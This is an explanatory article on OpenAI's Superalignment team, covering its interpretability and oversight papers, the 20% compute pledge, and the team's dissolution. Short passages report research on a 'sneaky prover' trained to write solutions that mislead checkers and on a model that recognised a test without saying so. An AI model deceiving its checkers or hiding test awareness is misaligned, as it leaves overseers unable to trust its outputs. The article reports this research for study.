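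The most interesting result is that as training went on, contractors with the same time limit got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, even though no people took part in the training. This is some evidence that a small model can stand in for a human checker, which the weak-to-strong experiments had to assume. The evidence is weaker for the sneaky solutions because those figures come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues described as potentially flawed.

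The final helpful prover was much more accurate than the model it started from, and its solutions were as easy to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax. They thought developers might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to rewrite the solution for readers.

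The researchers had tested the method on only one fairly easy dataset. The method also requires problems with known answers, which the cases Superalignment cared about most don't have. By December 2026, researchers were worried about reasoning that models don't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. A legible solution lets people check the answer, but it may not show how the model found that answer.

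### Explaining the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI's alignment researchers began using AI to study the inner workings of other AI systems before the Superalignment team existed. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* on 9 May 2023, two months before OpenAI announced the team. The work was an early trial of automated alignment research, using GPT-4 to explain neurons, which people had previously done by hand.

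A neuron in a language model is a small unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each word or word fragment the model reads. Researchers try to work out what a neuron responds to by looking at the text that activates it most. Bills and colleagues automated this in three steps, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* also describes:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "references to films".
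2. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in a passage.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer they match, the higher the explanation's score, up to a maximum of 1.

The researchers published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8, and most of these were for neurons that weren't very interesting. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, but the technique worked less well on larger models.

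Even a high score could be misleading. Gao, one of the researchers, found a neuron that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responded to every "stop" still got a high score. The scoring method rewarded explanations for covering cases where a neuron was active, but penalised them too little for covering cases where it wasn't.

OpenAI acknowledged further limits. A neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to something people have no word for. The explanations described only which text appeared alongside a neuron's activity, not what caused the activity or how it affected the model's output, so they could fail on unfamiliar text. OpenAI wrote that such methods were still far from being able to uncover dishonesty.

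### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

A single neuron may be the wrong thing to explain if it often has several functions. Superalignment's interpretability group looked for better units to explain using sparse autoencoders, a kind of neural network that other researchers had already used on smaller language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one on GPT-4 and published the results in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* in June 2024. Six of the nine authors had also worked on the neuron paper.

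For each token, the researchers recorded the list of numbers that GPT-4 computes five-sixths of the way through the network. They then trained the autoencoder to represent each list using only a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature would stand for one recognisable concept.

For a list of numbers *x*, the autoencoder computes

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

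The weights *W*₁ turn the list into a strength for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The weights *W*₂ turn the remaining strengths into *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original list, and *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts the weights and the offset to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Earlier autoencoders kept most features off with a penalty that also weakened the features that should have been strong.

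Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Many features often stop responding to anything during training. This happened to up to 90% of features when the researchers took no precautions, but to only 7% of the 16 million in the final version. An earlier autoencoder from Anthropic had 34 million features, of which only 12 million still worked.

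To see how much the dictionary left out, the researchers replaced GPT-4's numbers at that layer with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model as usual. GPT-4 then predicted the next word only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing a layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

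The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made a similar criticism of the whole field in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). He pointed out that when a model is already good, small increases in prediction error can undo a great deal of training, and that tracing a computation requires replacing several layers at once, which could increase the error further. Gao replied that he basically agreed. The missing part is a serious problem for safety work because nobody knows what is in it, and a lie detector built from the dictionary could fail to detect a lie that depends on it.

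Larger dictionaries generally did better on the group's tests, including one that checked whether single features matched known properties of a text, such as its sentiment. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to be reconstructed equally well. Gao and colleagues wrote that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to more than one kind of thing. They had also shown the autoencoder only 64 tokens of text at a time, which might be too short to capture GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

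### Interpretability by the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the aim behind this work, to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. His reasons included the need to investigate actual misbehaviour, such as AI systems' attacks on real computers. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

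The idea of explaining a model's activity in plain English has lasted better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers had similarly predicted activity from explanations, but only to score finished explanations. Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu worked on both projects. Anthropic used the new method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Since the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

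Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, now thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he wrote that the 2023 project could interpret about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons by its most generous measure. He and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Cammarata warned that the newer one depends on where researchers set their thresholds.

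If he is right, developers could study networks directly, often without sparse autoencoders. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) found the work well thought through but noted that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to commercial models with secret designs. OpenAI's Sam Altman paid particular attention to Cammarata's research during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

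### Papers without a team

Most of this research reached the public only after OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment.

| Work | Published | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations | 9 May 2023 | Alignment researchers, before Superalignment |
| Weak-to-strong experiments | 14 December 2023 | Superalignment, generalization |
| GPT-4 sparse autoencoders | June 2024 | Superalignment, interpretability |
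| CriticGPT | June 2024 | Superalignment, scalable oversight |
| Prover–verifier games | July 2024 | Superalignment, games |

Of these five works, only the weak-to-strong paper appeared during the team's ten and a half months, so counting only papers published by May 2024 would badly understate what its members had done. McAleese and colleagues had spent several months just collecting data for CriticGPT. The researchers who stayed had to finish without their leaders. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting their work after Leike and Sutskever left, and three of the prover–verifier paper's six authors were no longer at OpenAI when it came out.

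The late papers also left important follow-up work undone. Nobody had trained a model on critic-assisted ratings, tried the prover–verifier game on problems without known answers, or shown that the features found in GPT-4 could catch a safety problem. The team's end doesn't explain all of these gaps, since McAleese and colleagues had ruled out their ideal experiment because of its cost.

### The fast grants

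On 14 December 2023, the day it released the weak-to-strong paper, the team also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers to work on its problems. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* named Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as a partner but did not give his share. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI ran and publicised the programme. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

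Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

OpenAI was particularly interested in funding work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, but would also consider work on honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The announcement came before anyone had applied, so it does not show what the grants achieved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team who helped set up the programme, gave the deadline as 18 February in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his website, For Our Posterity. OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline, so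 applicants should have had answers by mid-March 2024, about two months before the team disbanded.

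## The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

The $10 million in grants was small compared with what OpenAI had promised its own research. The computing power it pledged in July 2023 was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, on his blog thezvi. The magazine reported that Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but began arguing for an in-house team instead in the spring of 2023. Leike told the reporters that it was "a pretty effective retention tool."

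Leike told Filan that OpenAI settled on 20% because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious but small enough to be believable. AIwire reported that on Twitter he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

Leike wanted so many processors because his team's main bet was to "turn compute into alignment". More processors would allow better AI critiques, automated interpretability on larger networks, and eventually more copies of the automated researcher. But in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at scale. So by his account, the team would need far more computing power later than at the start.

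### The wording

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" mean that the 20% applied only to compute the company had secured by 5 July 2023. Leike told both interviewers that secured compute meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered, so some of it may have been hardware that OpenAI did not have yet.

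Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more computing power. Leike said that depended on how things went. His team might need much less than it had been promised, or it might need more and have to ask for it. He was fairly confident that OpenAI would agree if the team had a good plan for using it. One of Wiblin's listeners had asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and that the pledge was much more than a threefold increase.

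That answer is fair, but it also supports the listener's point, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of a growing company. People who repeated the promise often left out the date, which made it sound like a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever own. Wiblin did this in his introduction to the interview, as did five US senators in a letter a year later.

The announcement is less clear about who would get the computing power. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and then dedicates the 20% "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team's work. Further down, OpenAI dedicates it to the problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many other teams to contribute. In the summer of 2023, well before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the promise, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem,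 "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team with more experience of large training runs might then use most of the processors to scale it up.

### What 20% over four years could mean

OpenAI also did not specify how fast it would provide the computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, that one person familiar with the team's work said nobody ever told its members how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

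This example uses invented numbers to show how much these readings differ. It treats a year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units and assumes that the company's total doubles every year after that. Percentages are shares of each year's total.

| Reading | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (total 200) | Year 3 (total 400) | Year 4 (total 800) | Units over four years |
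|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.63%) | 20 |
| 2 units a year, then the rest | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.75%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the growing total | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

The last row shows the popular misreading, which comes to 15 times as much computing power as the two smallest versions. Even under the most generous reading of the actual sentence, the promised share falls to 2.5% of the company's total by the fourth year.

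The second and third readings differ only in timing, but timing matters a great deal to a company short of chips. Fourteen units would take 14% of OpenAI's total computing power in the first year and less than 2% in the fourth. A late start also has a decent research justification, since the automated researcher was supposed to be nearly finished by mid-2026 and would need most of its computing power after that. But it requires the researchers to take most of the promise on trust. Over its ten and a half months, Superalignment would have been due about 17.5 units on the first reading, a little over 4 on the second, and fewer than 2 on the third. On the third reading, OpenAI could dissolve the team without having fallen behind schedule.

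### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

OpenAI divided its computing power among its teams in a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for extra processors, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn reported that Superalignment received its share through this ordinary process, and his sources described no separate reserve for the promised 20%.

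About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its share of computing power never came close to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company's leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, while Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. OODA Loop, a news site, carried a similar account from one member of the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

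The refusals matter more than the low share. A small share in the first year could have been part of a sensible plan, especially as Leike said his team was still working out how to spend the resources wisely. But if OpenAI repeatedly refused requests for processors the team had a use for, a lack of ideas can't explain the shortfall. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious projects, though the article doesn't describe any. The team did run the weak-to-strong experiments, which involved finetuning GPT-4 many times.

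Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. Five of them said that access got worse after the board dismissed Altman and he returned in November 2023. Sutskever stopped coming to work after that, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said that the team had been short of it from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, because a shortage can exist from the start and still get worse. But if the shortage began only in November, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the team lost Sutskever's influence, whereas a shortage from July would mean that the company never set aside the computing power it had just announced.

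### The 1–2% figure

The team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary of the New Yorker investigation by Tech Brew, a technology newsletter. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the figure comes from four people who worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of the team's computing power was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the passage includes no denial of the 1–2% figure.

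The 1–2% and 20% figures have different denominators, so they don't show that OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of its promise. Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the July 2023 base, whereas the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's computing power, presumably at the time the team was using it. In the units of the example, if OpenAI's total had already reached 200 when the team was getting 2% of it, the team would have been receiving 4 units a year, close to the 5 it was due on the second reading. If much of the 2023 hardware was still on order and OpenAI was running only 60 units, 2% would be 1.2 units.

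The 1–2% figure, if it is right, rules out the most generous reading, because 2% would equal 20 units only if OpenAI's total had grown tenfold within the team's ten and a half months. It doesn't rule out 5 units a year, and it fits the late schedule rather well. Old chips do less work in an hour, so if the four people were counting processors, the team's share of the useful computing power was smaller than 1–2%.

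The investigation's most damaging claim is that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been following a schedule that provided most of the computing power at the end, she could have told him that his team would get it later. The remark, as reported, suggests that at least one of the executives who decided on the team's requests did not regard the 20% as a plan. However, this is an account of a private conversation, and the quoted passage doesn't include Murati's side of it.

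Mowshowitz, under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", argues that OpenAI itself offered the pledge, let people make decisions based on it, and then told them it had never been realistic. Leike's comment about retention supports the claim that people relied on the pledge, since it gave researchers who might have left a reason to stay. But the heading goes too far, because OpenAI did hire people for the team and pay for large experiments, and Murati's remark, even if she made it, doesn't establish what Altman or Sutskever intended when they announced the pledge.

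### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their vested equity, which is a good reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't judge what each of them was in a position to know. The six people in Fortune, the four in the New Yorker and the one quoted by OODA Loop may overlap, so there could be as few as six sources or as many as eleven. Former members of a dissolved team also have some reason to remember it as short of resources, and researchers generally want more chips than they get.

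Two people complained of a shortage under their own names. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders, a former member of the team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Several anonymous accounts agree with them, so the shortage is well supported. But neither Leike nor Saunders gave a percentage, so the only evidence for the size of the shortfall is anonymous.

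OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, including orders, and how much it has since used on aligning superintelligence. It would also have to choose a unit, because counting processors, calculations or dollars would give different answers when some chips are much older than others. Neither the announcement nor the company's later statements to Congress included these figures.

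### The promise after the team

On 22 July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team, five senators asked Altman whether the company would honour its commitment. In their letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), they cited Kahn's article and asked what steps OpenAI was taking to reach 20% or, if it no longer intended to, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its 20% promise over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, and he still defined it as a share of the computing resources secured by July 2023. He gave no figure in his answer on this point for what OpenAI had spent so far. On 1 August, Altman posted a looser version, in which "safety efforts across the entire company"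 would get at least 20% of the computing resources. He attributed this to the previous July's announcement and, like the senators, left out the July 2023 cutoff.

Kwon was right that the pledge had never belonged to a single team, as Leike's interview with Wiblin confirms, but Kwon and Altman also changed its purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence. The same announcement described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and disinformation, as additional work already under way. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", can include all of that. OpenAI could therefore count the processors that screen ChatGPT conversations for abuse, or those that test a new model before release, towards a promise it had made for a different problem. This makes the pledge much easier to meet, and harder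 to check, since someone has to decide which work counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions better, for instance, can make it both safer and more profitable.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the promise unless it required 20% from the first year. Doing so would now cost very little compared with the company's other computing purchases. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed purchases of $250 billion in cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, and an agreement to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. If the original 20% was worth about a billion dollars, it comes to less than 0.2% of the Microsoft and Oracle contracts.

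## How the team was dissolved and what replaced it

Most of the people who told Fortune about the team's shortage of computing power said it got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, joined other board members in voting to dismiss Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Superalignment then had to seek its resources from Altman.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He must therefore have been considering it by November 2022, about eight months before OpenAI announced Superalignment with him as co-leader.

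### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on the board, personally told Altman that he was being dismissed, Fortune (2023) reported. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Many outsiders suspected a more dramatic reason. Reuters reported at the time that the dismissal might be related to a secret project on AI reasoning, and "What did Ilya see?" became a common question among people who follow AI, as Hetzner (2024) recalled in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*.

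The sworn testimony from 2026 supports the board's more mundane explanation. McCauley said the board was concerned about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's own senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers the deposition of Murati, who said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. The release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Safety was part of the dispute mainly because it was one of the subjects on which colleagues thought Altman had misled them.

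Altman told the same court that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He accepted that trust between them had broken down, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The board lost control almost immediately. Investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) report in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by Monday 20 November, Sutskever was saying he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and threatening to quit unless the board resigned.

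Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their board seats as a result of Altman's return. Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the same kind of safety experience. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a board-led investigation into the events before his dismissal cleared him.

Sutskever remained chief scientist and, in name, co-leader of Superalignment. But Hetzner described him as barely visible from then on, and Kahn's sources said he stopped coming to work. By either account, he can't have directed much of the team's research.

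### Two dismissals in April 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both primary authors on the weak-to-strong paper, lost their jobs at OpenAI in April 2024. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported that OpenAI had fired them for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was a member of Superalignment and an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov had worked on the safety team but had since moved to reasoning. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. The first reports did not establish what either man was alleged to have leaked.

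Aschenbrenner gave his account of his firing in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Transformer summarised in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a serious security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he said the department had called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive" for its warnings about the Chinese Communist Party.

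The alleged leak came some months later. Aschenbrenner had written a document about preparing for advanced AI and shared it with a few outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI and that he had first removed the sensitive details. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the date was no secret, because OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment in four years.

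That reply is weaker than it sounds. A company that sets a deadline for aligning superintelligence suggests when it thinks it might need the answer, but doesn't state when it expects AGI. Still, one line about dates would be a minor reason to fire someone, and Aschenbrenner said it was not the decisive one. He said OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so his word is the only source for this. His account also covers only his own case, so it doesn't explain why the company dismissed Izmailov.

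Aschenbrenner also said that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked him what he had done during the board crisis and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If his account is accurate, someone at OpenAI still doubted the whole team's loyalty five months after the crisis.

### The resignations of May 2024

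Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike followed within hours with a post that read, in full, "I resigned".

In his farewell, Sutskever called the company's progress miraculous, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and praised its leaders, including Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. He wrote that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. In an October 2025 deposition, he again said that he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He had gathered evidence against his chief executive for a year, so he may well have had other reasons too, but he hasn't cited concern about safety as one of them.

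On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. Over the past years, he wrote, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought the company was putting too little computing power into learning how to control AI much smarter than people, and that it was long overdue in getting serious about the consequences of AGI. He told colleagues that he was counting on them to change the culture from inside, as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

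The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research efforts. The company presented the change as integration and said it had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

If that is right, OpenAI was already breaking up the team before either leader announced his departure. In that case, the resignations can't have caused the reorganisation, but the reorganisation may have contributed to Leike's resignation. Aschenbrenner's explanation to Patel fits this order of events. He said that personnel changes after the board crisis led OpenAI to set new priorities and take things "in a different direction". However, OpenAI also had an obvious reason to date the decision earlier, because a planned merger would look better than a safety team collapsing after losing both its leaders.

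Altman first posted that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. On Saturday, Brockman posted a longer reply signed by both men. They wrote that they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that it was fine if this delayed those releases. According to the text reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Since nobody has a proven method for reaching AGI safely, they thought "empirical understanding" could help show how to do it.

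Altman and Brockman emphasized testing actual models, but they also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". Leike supported experimental work too, and his team had spent its short existence running experiments on GPT-4. He disagreed with them about how much OpenAI should spend now on problems that its current models did not yet have, and their reply gave no figures for this.

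### Separate teams and embedded researchers

Some people who worked on AI safety elsewhere thought the reorganisation could be an improvement. Several of them told The Information that it might have been a mistake from the start to separate Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research, partly because such a separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety or responsibility teams and, like OpenAI, argued that the work should happen throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a voice in company decisions.

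OpenAI's history offers some support for both sides. After ChatGPT's success, work on improving RLHF spread across many teams. Embedding the work in those teams suited it well because a better-behaved chatbot is also a better product. Research on supervising a superhuman model doesn't improve anything OpenAI can sell this year, so a manager with a launch deadline has little reason to protect it.

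Having a separate team did not protect alignment research. Superalignment had a public promise of computing power and a leader on the board, yet its members still described a struggle for processors. By several accounts the struggle got harder once Sutskever lost his influence, which suggests that having a senior person willing to argue for the work mattered more than whether the researchers had their own team. Such a person could also argue for researchers spread across many teams, but Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had done this for Superalignment, both left OpenAI in May 2024.

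### Counting the departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Goldman in August that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He did not think those who left had planned it together. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 |
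|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Early in the year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | April (dismissed) |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning, earlier on the safety team | April (dismissed) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | April |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment co-leader, chief scientist | May |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-leader, head of alignment | May |
| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeff Wu | Superalignment | By late August |
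| Steven Bills | Alignment, including the neuron explanations | By late August |
| Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | AGI safety, team not given | By late August |
| John Schulman | Cofounder, alignment lead | August |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | October |
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems | November |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | End of the year |

The table combines Goldman's list with the earlier exits that Hetzner and The Information reported, and with later ones. The newsletter Obsolete gives the months when Schulman and Weng left. Fourteen of the people in the table had left by late August, but the match with Kokotajlo's count may be a coincidence, because he didn't tell Goldman whom he was counting. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on friends who still worked there. He also decided who belonged in the original 30, and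 a stricter or looser definition of AGI safety would change the percentage.

OpenAI did not dispute his numbers. A spokesperson did not address how many researchers had left, but said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and others.

Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a chilling effect on employees who wanted to publish about the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. Goldman also reported the opposing view of researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered AGI decades away and the fears about it overblown.

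The team lost the most researchers from its best-known project, the weak-to-strong paper. Five of the paper's primary authors (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner and Wu) were no longer at OpenAI by the end of August. Leo Gao, another primary author, stayed to finish the study of GPT-4's internal features, and half of the prover–verifier paper's authors were still at OpenAI in July. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams that let them work on similar projects.

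### A committee and a mission team

On 27 May 2024, ten days after Leike explained his resignation, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Its members were four directors: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor. They had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, after which the company would publish the recommendations it adopted, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old one*.

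The committee did not replace Superalignment, despite that headline. It was set up to recommend decisions about OpenAI's projects, whereas the team had been set up to invent new alignment methods. The committee was also unlikely to reassure anyone who shared Leike's doubts, because Altman was helping to review safeguards for which he was responsible as chief executive, and its four members made up half of the eight-person board that would receive their advice. In August, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, joined the board.

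AGI Readiness, Brundage's policy group, lasted until October 2024. OpenAI offered the group's members the chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell testified that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left.

By then OpenAI had another team with a similar name, Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced on 25 September 2024 with Joshua Achiam as its leader. According to Data Phoenix, its six or seven members explained the company's mission to employees and the public and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. The name referred to aligning the organisation, and the team had no mandate to work out how to train a superhuman model. OpenAI disbanded this team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That was in early 2026, judging by Panda (2026), in *OpenAI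 restructures mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist and had left by July, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026).

### Safety at the Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charitable mission, and his lawyers used the closure of OpenAI's safety teams as evidence. Although the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), the jury heard a good deal about those risks.

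Campbell testified that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without the kind of work the two teams had done. Sutskever, who had led Superalignment, said that the team had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term", according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Musk's expert on nonprofits, the law professor David Schizer, was asked a hypothetical question based on what Musk's lawyers hoped to prove. He said that a board should not tolerate the release of a model without the proper safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

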